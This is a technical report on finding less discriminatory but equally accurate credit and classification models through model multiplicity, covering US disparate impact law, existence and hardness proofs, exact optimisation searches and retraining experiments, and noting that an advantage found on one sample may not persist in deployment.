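# Searching Equally Accurate Models for Less Discriminatory Classifiers: Existence on Fixed Data and Performance in Deployment

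## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Lenders, employers and landlords in the United States use statistical models to help decide whom to accept, and acceptance rates under these models often differ between groups. A less discriminatory algorithm (LDA) is a model that serves a firm's purpose about as well as the model the firm uses or would otherwise use, but has a smaller gap between the groups' acceptance rates. One way to look for an LDA that takes fairly little work is to train the same kind of model many times and keep the version with the smallest gap.

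Suppose a lender trains 100 versions of a credit model on its records of past borrowers, changing only arbitrary details of the training. It tests each version on 2,000 borrowers, half from each of two groups, whom it kept out of that version's training. Every version predicts repayment correctly for about 80 percent of them, but the approval gaps range from 6.5 to 17.5 percentage points. The lender's current model, the baseline model, has a gap of 12 points. The lender picks the version with the 6.5-point gap and uses it on next year's applicants. Those applicants' data played no part in the choice, so the gap among them may be closer to 12 points than to 6.5.

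### Accuracy, selection rate and disparity

A binary classifier sorts people into two classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Write $h(x)=1$ when the classifier approves a person with features $x$ (income, debts, payment history) and $h(x)=0$ when it refuses. Many credit models first produce a score, and the lender makes a classifier out of the score by setting a cutoff. Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that turn out to be right. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the classifier approves, and disparity is the difference between two groups' selection rates in percentage points. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, write it as

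$$Q(h)=\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid \text{reference group}]-\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid \text{protected group}].$$

This formula does not include repayment, so anyone who knows the decisions and the applicants' groups can compute a disparity. Accuracy can be measured only after the loans come due.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate but differ widely in disparity, because they can make errors on different people. Suppose 60 of 100 people from group A would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 people from group B would.

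| | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, group A | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| Model 1, group B | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Model 2, group A | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Model 2, group B | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Each model makes 40 errors in 200 decisions, so each is 80 percent accurate. Each approves 110 people, 20 of whom will default, and if the loans are of equal size, the lender has no financial reason to prefer either one. Yet the disparity is 30 points under Model 1 and 10 under Model 2. How much the disparity can change without changing accuracy depends on the number of errors. A perfect classifier would approve 60 people from A and 50 from B, and no other classifier could match its accuracy with a smaller disparity.

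### Where equally accurate models come from

Some choices in training a model are arbitrary. The random seed determines the pseudo-random numbers that the training program uses, for instance to set a neural network's starting weights. The developer may resample the data, drawing a new random subset or a "bootstrap" sample in which some records are repeated and others are left out. Neural networks usually adjust their weights after each small batch of records, so the order of the data affects the final weights. The developer may also train on a random subset of the features. Training variation means the differences between models that come only from such choices. It arises even for methods with a single exact solution, such as ordinary least squares regression, because a different division of the data gives a different solution.

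*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes these arbitrary choices from intentional ones, which a developer makes knowing their likely effect, and from conventional ones, which follow habit. Adding a fairness penalty to the training is an intentional choice, because the developer can expect it to reduce the disparity. No one can predict how a particular random seed will affect the disparity, so the only way to exploit an arbitrary choice like this is to train several models and compare them.

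The idea that many models can be about equally good predates its use in discrimination law. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same incident. He trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. With decision trees, removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. Breiman saw this as a problem for explaining the data, because each of the 32 networks gave a different picture of it and their error rates gave no reason to believe one over another.

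Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, moved the concern from explanations to the people being classified. They built an example with 100 data points and four linear classifiers. Each classifier gets 25 points wrong, the fewest possible for a linear classifier, but each gets a different 25 wrong, so any two disagree on half the points. They also found this pattern in real data on COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. One model was only 1 percent less accurate than the best model but contradicted it on over 17 percent of the people.

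*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) introduced the broader term "model multiplicity" for equally accurate models that differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. The paper also distinguishes differences in individual predictions from differences in group approval rates, which is important for a search like the lender's. Two models can disagree about many individuals while each group's approval rate is the same under both, because the differences cancel out. The 17 percent in the COMPAS data therefore shows that the choice of model matters to individuals, but not that it changes a disparity, which has to be measured separately.

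Researchers call the whole collection of about equally good models the Rashomon set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it relative to a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z)\le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z)+\epsilon\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the loss (a measure of prediction error), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole population. Marx and colleagues use nearly the same definition but average over the training data, as do Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Allocation Multiplicity*. This matters because a model can be within the tolerance on a firm's records but outside it for the population they came from. Nobody can list the full set for neural networks and other flexible models, so the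 lender's 100 versions are a small sample from it.

### Four kinds of data

The lender fits its models to training data, then compares them on evaluation data to choose one. It does not use test data until it has chosen. Deployment data are the records of the people on whom it then uses the chosen model. Some authors use these terms differently. For example, the developer in Hays and colleagues' paper chooses a model using what they call the test split, so this report counts that split as evaluation data.

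Selective labels are outcomes known only for the people a decision-maker selected. A lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. This affects the example because all 2,000 people in each of the lender's checks were borrowers, while next year's applicants will include many people like those it used to refuse.

Holding back test data guards against the selection effect, in which the best-looking of many noisy measurements tends to look better than it is. Hays and colleagues distinguish a model's true disparity $Q(h)$ over the population from its measured disparity $\hat{Q}(h;S)$ on a finite sample $S$. The developer sees only the measured disparity and picks the model that minimises it, but applicants are affected by the true disparity.

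A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If all 100 versions had a true disparity of exactly 12 points, with approval rates of 60 and 48 percent, and the lender checked each version on a fresh sample of 1,000 people per group, each measured disparity would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The smallest of the 100 measurements would on average be about 2.5 standard errors below the true disparity, at roughly 6.5 points, and the largest would be near 17.5. Chance alone would then produce the entire spread the lender saw. The effect should usually be smaller in real searches, though how much smaller is an empirical question. Their evaluation samples overlap or coincide, and the models agree about most applicants, so much of the sampling error shifts every model's measurement in the same direction without changing their ranking.

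### The legal test and the duty to search

Interest in these searches comes largely from disparate impact doctrine, the part of US civil rights law that reaches practices with discriminatory effects whether or not anyone intended them. The Supreme Court first set it out in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about an employer's education and testing requirements. A case runs in three steps, which Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, illustrate with a loan. A rejected applicant first shows that the lender approves men and women at different rates. The lender may then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need, for example that its model predicts default reasonably well. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. (For credit,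 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed the disparate-impact provisions from its main anti-discrimination regulation with effect from July 21, 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a change now under challenge in court, as reported by Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.)

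Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, connected the third step to multiplicity. A model that misclassifies one person in ten could have misclassified any of the ten, so there are ten equally accurate models, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the population. Some of those models spread their errors so that the groups' selection rates are closer together. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to choose the one with the smallest disparity. They therefore conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one "almost always" exists.

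From there they argue that the firm should have a legal duty to search for LDAs, because it has the data, staff and training code and already compares candidate models during development. A rejected applicant usually has none of these resources. Black and colleagues want the firm to show, as part of its business defence, that it made a reasonable search before deploying the model, and they want regulators to require such searches as well. They find some support in older cases such as *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), in which a federal appeals court held that an employer claiming business necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose as well with less racial impact. Later courts mostly put the burden of producing an alternative on the plaintiff. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a shorter version of the argument, Black, Koepke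 and colleagues (2024) say courts should instead ask what reasonable steps the defendant took to find one.

"Almost always" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Black and colleagues explain in a footnote that they infer it from experiments, which suggest that the set of equally accurate models is often large, so a firm is very unlikely to have already found the least discriminatory one. Some other model therefore probably has a smaller disparity, but perhaps by only a tenth of a point. Their definition of an LDA requires a "meaningful reduction", and they grant that a search may fail to find a large one because a baseline with few errors leaves few to rearrange, nobody knows beforehand which changes will help most, and searching costs money.

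They also write that, for algorithms, it is "straightforward" to determine whether an alternative is less discriminatory. That is true for a given table of applicants, but determining it for people who have not applied yet is the hardest part of the problem.

### Existence, findability and persistence

The statement that the lender's search "works" combines three claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence for another.

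Existence is the claim that, for a given dataset or a fully known population, some model is about as accurate as the baseline and has a smaller disparity. When models are both chosen and judged on the same such group of people, that group is a fixed population, and existence can be proved mathematically. Findability is the claim that a developer with a limited budget, ordinary software and a particular kind of model can find such a model. Laufer and colleagues are right to treat the two separately, because a better classifier may exist among all possible decision rules without turning up in 100 retrainings of a credit model.

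Persistence is the claim that the chosen model remains less discriminatory than the baseline for people whose data were not used to choose it. Jain and colleagues note that several studies have shown that LDAs exist for fixed populations, but the one a firm picks may be more discriminatory when applied to new people. Ganesh and colleagues similarly warn that training many models and selecting among them risks overfitting, meaning that the choice suits the peculiarities of one sample. D-hacking is when a firm, whether by accident or by design, chooses or reports a model for a favourable fairness result that does not generalise beyond its sample.

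The natural measure of persistence is the retained advantage, which is the baseline's disparity minus the chosen model's disparity, both measured on the same new data. Suppose that among next year's applicants the old model would have had a gap of 15 points and the new one has a gap of 11. The retained advantage is 4 points, compared with an advantage of 5.5 on the evaluation data, so most of the advantage survived even though the new model's own gap grew from 6.5 to 11. If the old model's gap had been 10 on those same applicants, the retained advantage would be minus 1, and the lender would have had a smaller gap by keeping the old model.

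The selection effect can shrink an advantage even when new applicants come from the same population as the old ones. Distribution shift, a difference between the population a firm used in development and the one it encounters in deployment, can shrink or increase the advantage. A recession can cause such a shift, as can a new advertising campaign that brings in younger borrowers. Checking the 100 versions on 200,000 past borrowers instead of 2,000 would remove most of the noise from the lender's choice, but it would not measure how the versions perform on applicants the campaign has yet to reach.

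## Proofs and exact searches on a fixed population

Existence is the easiest of the three claims to prove, because a proof can assume that the lender knows the features and group of every applicant in a fixed population, and in some cases who will repay. Laufer and colleagues make such assumptions on purpose, since whatever is impossible for a fully informed firm is also impossible for a real one. But a real firm may not be able to do everything a fully informed firm can, so proving that a less discriminatory classifier exists does not show that a lender can find it.

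### One rule for two datasets

The broadest result of this kind is Proposition 1 of Laufer and colleagues. Suppose a lender knows whether each of 2,000 past borrowers repaid and which group each of 1,000 new applicants belongs to. If no two of these 3,000 people have identical features, some rule is perfectly accurate on the borrowers and has zero disparity among the applicants.

The proof uses the fact that when everyone's features are unique, a rule can work like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each person. The rule approves each borrower who repaid and refuses each one who defaulted. For the applicants, it can make any decisions that equalise the approval rates, such as approving exactly half of each group or refusing everybody. Duplicates are rare in data that record income to the dollar and credit history to the day, so the uniqueness condition will often hold or nearly hold.

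This rule beats every baseline that makes at least one mistake on the borrowers and has any gap among the applicants, so we learn almost nothing about a particular baseline from the rule's existence. The entries for the applicants have no connection to whether they would repay, and the table has no entry for person 3,001. Nobody could write the table without seeing both datasets. A rejected applicant who sues the lender may have seen both, but the lender had not when it chose its model. This is one reason Laufer and colleagues look for a narrower legal definition of an LDA.

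### How accurate a model must be before a gap is unavoidable

A perfect classifier approves each group at its base rate, the share of members who would repay, so it leaves a gap in approval rates whenever the base rates differ, as in the earlier example. Theorem 1 of Laufer and colleagues gives the level of performance at which a gap becomes unavoidable.

They measure a model's value to the firm by

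$$U(h)=\text{TPR}-\lambda\,\text{FPR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of eventual defaulters whom it approves. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the firm counts the FPR against the TPR. A perfect rule has a utility of 1.

Let group 1 have the higher base rate, $BR_1$, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the sizes of the groups. Among everyone together, $n_+$ people would repay and $n_-$ would default. Start from the perfect rule and look for the cheapest errors that narrow the gap. Refusing a good borrower from group 2 or approving a defaulter from group 1 would cost utility and widen the gap, which leaves two useful kinds of error:

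- Refusing a good borrower from group 1 lowers utility by $1/n_+$ and the gap by $1/n_1$. The price per unit of gap is $n_1/n_+$.
- Approving a defaulter from group 2 lowers utility by $\lambda/n_-$ and the gap by $1/n_2$. The price per unit of gap is $\lambda n_2/n_-$.

Neither price changes as the errors accumulate, and there are always enough people of either kind to close the whole gap. The best strategy therefore uses only the cheaper kind. Write $c=\min[n_1/n_+,\ \lambda n_2/n_-]$. Closing the whole gap leaves a utility of

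$$U^*=1-c\,(BR_1-BR_2).$$

If the baseline's utility is $U^*$ or less, a rule with zero disparity serves the firm at least as well. If it is higher, no such rule exists. (The number of errors needed may not be whole, so the theorem allows randomised decisions.)

The same reasoning gives the smallest possible disparity for a baseline above the threshold. The firm can give up $1-U(h^0)$ in utility before the alternative becomes worse than the baseline $h^0$, and at a price of $c$ this buys a reduction of $(1-U(h^0))/c$. The smallest disparity is therefore

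$$\Delta_{\min}=(BR_1-BR_2)-\frac{1-U(h^0)}{c}.$$

The printed theorem has a different expression here, which gives a disparity of 100 points when the baseline is perfect. This looks like a mistake, since the proof supports the version above.

If group 1 has 600 people with a base rate of 0.5, group 2 has 400 with a base rate of 0.3, and $\lambda=1$, then 420 people would repay and 580 would default. For each unit of the gap closed, refusing good borrowers from group 1 lowers the share of good borrowers approved by 600/420, or about 1.43, while approving defaulters from group 2 raises the share of defaulters approved by 400/580, or about 0.69. The second change is smaller, so the threshold uses 0.69 and the 0.2 difference in base rates, which gives $1-0.69\times0.2$, or about 0.862.

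| Baseline utility | Group 2 defaulters approved by the best alternative | Smallest possible disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 20 points |
| 0.95 | 29 | 12.75 points |
| 0.90 | 58 | 5.5 points |
| 0.862 | 80 | 0 |

At the threshold, the alternative still gets 920 of 1,000 decisions right, and few credit models are that accurate. Model 1 in the earlier table of 200 applicants was right 80 percent of the time. Its utility is about 0.60, below the threshold of about 0.91 for those applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a firm can rarely defend a gap by arguing that the gap is mathematically unavoidable at its model's level of accuracy.

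They are right about that defence, but the theorem doesn't provide a model that the lender could use instead. The alternative in the example approves 80 people who will default, all from group 2, and refuses every other defaulter. Only someone who already knew the outcomes could apply it. Laufer and colleagues warn that many of the combinations of utility and disparity that the theorem allows are unattainable for any reasonable model.

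### Why the best rule is hard to find and a nearly best one is not

Their complexity result concerns a more realistic kind of rule, which uses an applicant's features but not the outcome. People with the same features form a type, and the rule must approve or refuse everyone in it. The firm knows what share of each group belongs to each type and how likely each type is to repay. Approving a type therefore changes utility and the gap by fixed amounts, either of which can be negative. For example, approving a type that contains 5 percent of group 1 and 2 percent of group 2 adds 3 percentage points to the gap. To find an LDA, the firm must choose a set of types to approve that yields at least as much utility as the baseline and a gap closer to zero. With 50 types, there are about a quadrillion possible sets.

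Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether an LDA exists is NP-complete. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Their proof uses Subset Sum, a known NP-complete problem that asks whether some of the numbers in a list of positive and negative integers add up to zero. They turn any such list into a population of applicants.

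For the list 3, 4, 5 and −8, each number becomes a type whose size is twice the number's absolute value, and everyone in these types would repay. Positive numbers become members of group 1 and negative numbers members of group 2, so 3 becomes six people in group 1 and −8 becomes sixteen people in group 2. Group 1 also gets one more good borrower, as a separate type, and the baseline approves only this person. A final type, containing only defaulters, makes the two groups equal in size. It is so large that approving it would lose more utility than all the other types could gain.

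The baseline's gap is one person. Every other usable type has an even number of people, all from one group, so a rule with a smaller gap must have a gap of exactly zero. It must also approve somebody, or it would be less useful than the baseline. Approving the types for 3, 5 and −8 works because 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, so the rule selects sixteen people from each group. A method that could quickly find an LDA in every population where one exists could therefore also solve Subset Sum quickly.

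The difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. If the lender does not care about differences in disparity below a margin $\epsilon$, say a tenth of a percentage point, it can round each type's contribution to the gap to a fine grid. It can then go through the types one by one, recording only the most useful set of types that reaches each rounded total. With $n$ types and a grid spacing of $\epsilon/n$, the rounding errors add up to at most $\epsilon$, and the running time grows roughly as $n^2/\epsilon$ instead of doubling with every new type.

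In their appendix, Laufer and colleagues make the stronger claim that a firm can come within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the smallest disparity in time proportional to $n^3/\epsilon$. They omit the proof, and the claim seems to conflict with their own hardness result. In the populations built from Subset Sum, the only better rule has a disparity of zero, so coming within any factor of it requires finding it exactly. The version with a fixed margin does hold, and it is enough to support their legal point that a firm need not worry about missing an improvement too small to matter. However, it requires the full distribution, and they stress that it does not show how to learn a nearly optimal model from a sample.

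### The fairest list of decisions

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find the fairest model in a Rashomon set exactly, in little more time than it takes to sort the applicants. They can do this because they define a model differently, as any list of $N$ yes-or-no decisions for $N$ people. This gives $2^N$ models, and two people with identical features may receive different decisions. They call the sufficiently accurate lists the "largest possible Rashomon set".

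Their reference model is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows each person's true probability $p_i$ of a positive outcome but not the outcome itself, and predicts "yes" when $p_i$ exceeds one half. They describe every other model by a flip vector $\theta$, a list with a 1 for each person whose decision differs from the reference and a 0 for everyone else. Flipping person $i$ adds $w_i=|2p_i-1|$ expected errors. For someone with a 52 percent chance of repaying, the reference decision is right 52 percent of the time and the flipped one 48 percent, so the flip costs 0.04 of an error. For someone with a 95 percent chance it costs 0.9. The Rashomon set for a tolerance $\epsilon$ is then

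$$R_N(\epsilon)=\Big\{\theta\in\{0,1\}^N:\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \theta_i w_i\le\epsilon\Big\}.$$

Finding the fairest model in this set is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most value into a bag with a weight limit. Here each item is a flip, its weight is the expected errors it adds, its value is how much it narrows the gap, and the weight limit is $N\epsilon$.

Knapsack problems are also NP-hard in general, but this one is easier because its items have only two possible values. If group A has the higher approval rate, turning an approval in A into a refusal narrows the gap by $1/|A|$, and turning a refusal in group B into an approval narrows it by $1/|B|$. No other flip helps. Within each group, the best flips are those that lose the least accuracy, so the only open question is how many to take from each group. The algorithm sorts each group's flips by accuracy loss and starts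 with as many from A as the limit allows. It then removes these one at a time, adds as many flips from B as the limit now allows, and records the best combination. This pass takes time proportional to $N$, and the sorting takes time proportional to $N\log N$. The problem Laufer and colleagues studied has no such ordering, because each type can move the gap by a different amount.

Reversing an approval in group A reduces accuracy least when the person is just above the 50 percent cutoff, and reversing a refusal in group B reduces it least when the person is just below. The fairest model therefore sets a higher cutoff for A and a lower one for B. A lender could apply these cutoffs to new applicants, but it would then treat equally risky people differently because of their group, which may itself be illegal. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far a firm may use protected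 characteristics to reduce a disparity.

They tried the method on three public datasets:

- German Credit has 1,000 people, and the model predicts who is a high credit risk. The groups are women and men.
- Adult has 46,443 people, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups are again women and men.
- Heritage Health has 184,308 people, and the model predicts who will spend time in hospital that year. The groups are people over 60 and everyone else.

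Eliminating the disparity reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit and Heritage Health, and by slightly more than 2 points on Adult. The loss on Adult was probably larger in part because its groups differ more in the data. In Adult, 30.9 percent of men and 11.2 percent of women have high incomes, a gap of 19.7 points, while the corresponding gaps in the other two datasets are 7.5 and 9 points.

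Such small losses in accuracy can reduce disparity substantially because changing decisions near the cutoff adds few expected errors. On German Credit, the disparity disappeared at a tolerance of 0.4 percentage points, or four additional expected errors among 1,000 people. To achieve this, the algorithm changed the decisions of 11.6 percent of the women and 3.3 percent of the men, about 59 people in total.

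Random sampling reduced the gap less than direct optimisation did. On German Credit, the fairest of 40 random draws from the Rashomon set would reduce the gap by 46 percent at a tolerance of 2 points, five times the tolerance the optimiser needed to remove the gap. On Heritage Health, random draws from the full set achieved little. Dai and colleagues also trained 1,000 logistic regressions (a standard linear method for predicting probabilities) with varying settings. On Heritage Health, these did better than the random draws but worse than direct optimisation.

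The random lists did poorly even though the German Credit set contains about $6\times10^{119}$ models at this tolerance. Dai and colleagues prove that in a very large dataset, whether a random model flips one person's prediction is independent of whether it flips another's. Thousands of undirected flips then largely average out, so even the best of 40 random models will have nearly the same gap as the rest. That would explain why sampling worked better on 1,000 people than on 184,308.

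Retrained models differ from random lists because changing one weight shifts the scores of many similar people at once. They also stay much closer to the reference model. On average, the logistic regressions used only about 40 percent of the allowed accuracy loss on German Credit, 15 percent on Adult and 2 percent on Heritage Health. A lender that retrains its model therefore explores a small part of the largest possible Rashomon set, and the size of the full set is a poor guide to how much disparity varies within that part.

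Dai and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of generalisation. They score accuracy with the probabilities $p_i$ instead of the actual outcomes, so a model gains nothing by memorising who happened to repay. These probabilities are unknown in real data, so they estimated them with logistic regression, training on four fifths of the data and predicting the remaining fifth. When they used XGBoost instead, a method that combines many decision trees, the optimised results barely changed. But none of the sampled logistic regressions now fell within 2 points of the reference on German Credit or Heritage Health, so whether a trained model counted as "about equally accurate" depended on how the probabilities were estimated. They also measured the disparity on the same people whose decisions they had optimised, so a gap of zero is evidence that such decisions exist for those people, but not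 that the gap would stay at zero for new people.

### Exact searches among usable models

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) restricts the search to linear classifiers, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of the applicant's features is high enough. Lenders already use such models and can apply one to any new applicant once its weights are found.

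They write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the model's weights and a variable for each applicant that is 1 if the model misjudges that person and 0 otherwise. The alternative may not refuse a larger share of good borrowers or approve a larger share of defaulters than the baseline, unless the auditor allows some slack. These limits are stricter than requiring equal accuracy, because a model could keep its accuracy by refusing fewer good borrowers and approving more defaulters, at a cost to the lender. Within them, the program minimises the disparity, which in their experiments was the gap between the groups' false negative rates (the shares of good borrowers refused). The method can also handle approval rates.

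A standard solver uses branch and bound. It splits the possible models into cases, such as those that misclassify applicant 17 and those that do not. For each case, it first solves an easier problem in which a mistake can be a fraction between 0 and 1. The solution gives a lower bound on the gap of any real model in that case. If this bound is higher than the gap of the best model found so far, the solver can discard the whole case without examining its models. Otherwise, it splits the case again.

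The best model found gives an upper bound on the smallest achievable gap, and the lowest remaining floor gives a lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has proved that no linear model within the error limits has a smaller gap on that dataset. If the lower bound is close to the baseline's own gap, or if no linear model satisfies the error limits, the lender has proof that no worthwhile alternative exists in this class. Retraining cannot provide such proof, because 100 failed attempts do not rule out success on the next. The proof covers only linear models that use the same features on the same data, and Gillis and colleagues note that a different kind of model might still succeed.

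They ran 18 audits using German Credit, the Adult income data and a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. For each of the three datasets, they trained a logistic regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) as baselines. They audited both baselines under ordinary conditions, after the lender tightened its standards, and after a fall in the repayment rate. Each time, they trained the baseline on 60 percent of the data, searched for an alternative on another 20 percent and kept the last 20 percent for testing.

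The search found a linear model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits, and in 14 of them the solver proved within an hour that no linear model could do better. Some of the reductions were large. For the logistic regression on the FICO data, the gap between applicants with short and long credit files fell from 13.9 to 3.3 points. On the income data, the baselines had gaps of at most 2.5 points, so there was little room for improvement. The count of 18 slightly overstates the result because Gillis and colleagues allowed half a point of slack in the error limits when the baseline was a random forest. They acknowledge that on German Credit, no linear alternative to the forest exists without that slack.

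In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) used exact search to find the smallest and largest differences in selection rates between groups among models of nearly equal accuracy. They studied decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees whose branches can rejoin, and scoring systems, which are linear models with whole-number weights that a person can add up by hand. Among models within 1 percent of the best possible training accuracy, they found some that strongly favoured a protected group and others that strongly disfavoured it. Limiting how many features a model could use narrowed the range. One of their example scoring systems, which predicts credit card default, adds two points to a woman's risk score. An exact search will use group membership like this whenever it is among the permitted features, so a lender would have to exclude it before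 running the search.

The audits by Gillis and colleagues also give an early indication of whether an optimal model still performs well on people outside the data used to find it. On the test data, the alternative still had a smaller gap than the baseline in 15 of the 18 audits, but it often exceeded the error limits it had met to qualify as an alternative. These are the results for the logistic regressions under ordinary conditions, with the baseline's figure first and the alternative's second.

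| Dataset | Gap on search data | Gap on test data | Defaulters approved, search data | Defaulters approved, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9 → 3.3 | 10.2 → 2.3 | 9.6% → 8.6% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German Credit | 12.3 → 0.0 | 6.9 → 4.7 | 30.5% → 28.8% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Adult income | 0.9 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 4.3 | 1.2% → 1.1% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

In all 12 audits on the FICO and German data, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters in the test data than the baseline did. (On the income data, "defaulters" are people with low incomes.) German Credit was the worst case because the search had only about 200 applicants and 56 features, so it could find weights that fit those applicants almost perfectly. The resulting model approved every good borrower in the search data, which made the gap zero, but it also approved nearly two thirds of the defaulters in the test data. This leniency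 probably explains some of its remaining advantage on the test data, because a model that refuses few good borrowers in either group can't have a large gap between the groups.

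## Retraining experiments: how much disparity varies at equal accuracy

Unlike an exact search, retraining samples only the models that ordinary training produces, so it can help a lender only if those models differ in disparity. Hays and colleagues trained about four million models to test a rule for when to stop searching, and their results also show how much disparity varies among the models.

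The experiments used the Adult income data and two other public datasets. In Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks built from US census surveys, the model predicts whether someone in Alabama has a job. In HMDA, the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, the model predicts whether a 2017 application in New York led to a mortgage. The two groups are White people and everyone else.

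The researchers drew 3,000 people at random from each dataset, split them into a training part and an evaluation part, and trained a model. They repeated the split and the training 5,000 times on the same 3,000 people, then repeated the whole process for 45 different draws. The methods were logistic regression, small random forests of ten shallow trees, and gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier trees' errors. The highest and lowest disparities were often about 20 points apart, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 points.

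Hays and colleagues treated each full dataset as the population and measured every model on all of it, so this variation includes no sampling error. If one model has a disparity of 8 points and another 14, they treat that population differently. A lender would have only the disparities measured on its evaluation data, and chance alone could produce the spread in the lender's checks on 2,000 borrowers.

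The 20 points are also the distance between the extremes of 225,000 models. The typical differences were much smaller:

| Data and method | Average disparity (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 9.8 | 1.0 | 82.4% |
| Adult, random forest | 6.0 | 1.3 | 81.8% |
| Adult, boosted trees | 10.9 | 1.3 | 82.1% |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 7.3 | 1.5 | 78.0% |
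| Folktables, random forest | 3.2 | 1.4 | 81.0% |
| Folktables, boosted trees | 6.3 | 1.3 | 80.8% |
| HMDA, logistic regression | 30.0 | 2.1 | 73.4% |
| HMDA, random forest | 19.2 | 5.2 | 74.8% |
| HMDA, boosted trees | 19.4 | 1.3 | 78.0% |

If disparities follow a bell curve, the best of 100 models would again be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. A lender that knew the true disparities would then gain between 2.5 and 5.3 points in eight of the nine cases. Even this range is probably too high, because the standard deviations pool all 45 draws and a lender has only one dataset to retrain on.

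The ninth case, random forests on HMDA, looks more promising at 13 points, but it is also the main exception to the rule that the gap can be reduced with little loss of accuracy. Choosing the forest with the lowest disparity could lower accuracy by about 5 points. One possible reason is that some of these forests approved nearly everyone, which leaves almost no gap but makes them poor predictors.

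Hays and colleagues warn that lenders may see less variation than this. Credit datasets often hold hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and a model trained on more data depends less on which records were sampled. For a logistic regression with a fixed set of features, this variation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. With 300,000 records instead of 3,000, the standard deviation of 2.1 points on HMDA would fall to about 0.2, and the best of 100 models would improve on the average by only half a point. But lenders also use many more features, which tends to increase variation, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a large lender could reduce disparity by retraining.

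### Which accidents of training matter

For logistic regression, the variation in that experiment came from how the data were split. Neural networks add other sources of variation. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) separated two of them, the starting weights and the order of the data, in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They trained small networks 50 times for each set-up to predict income from census records, and measured the gap in error rates between men and women.

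Almost all the variation came from the order of the training data rather than the starting weights. Networks trained with the same data order but different starting weights had gaps that rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.04 when the starting weights stayed fixed and the order changed. The results for selection rates were nearly the same, at 0.96 and 0.03.

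The gap kept moving even after accuracy had settled, sometimes by a lot from one epoch (a full pass through the data) to the next. The last batches had the most influence on it. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at some point was almost twice as large as in any other group. A few batches with more or fewer of these women could therefore shift the gap while hardly affecting overall accuracy.

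Ganesh and colleagues found that the disparity at different epochs of one neural network training run had nearly the same distribution as the final disparity of 200 separate runs. Choosing among the models saved after each of the last 50 epochs worked about as well as choosing among 50 models trained from scratch, so searching this way takes much less computation.

They could also control the gap deliberately through data order. Ending training with batches that contained equal numbers of high- and low-earning women reduced the gap about as much as established fairness methods did, and a ratio of one to three increased it. A developer who knows these effects is no longer choosing the data order arbitrarily. All these comparisons used one fixed test split, so they show large differences among models on those people, but not whether the best model would stay best on others.

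*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) also found large seed effects in speech recognition, comparing six training runs of a model that differed only in their seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, results varied across seeds 2.7 times as widely as the uncertainty interval from a single run would suggest. Such an interval accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training, so a developer who trains one model and reports the usual interval will understate how much the result could have differed.

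### What averaging many models does

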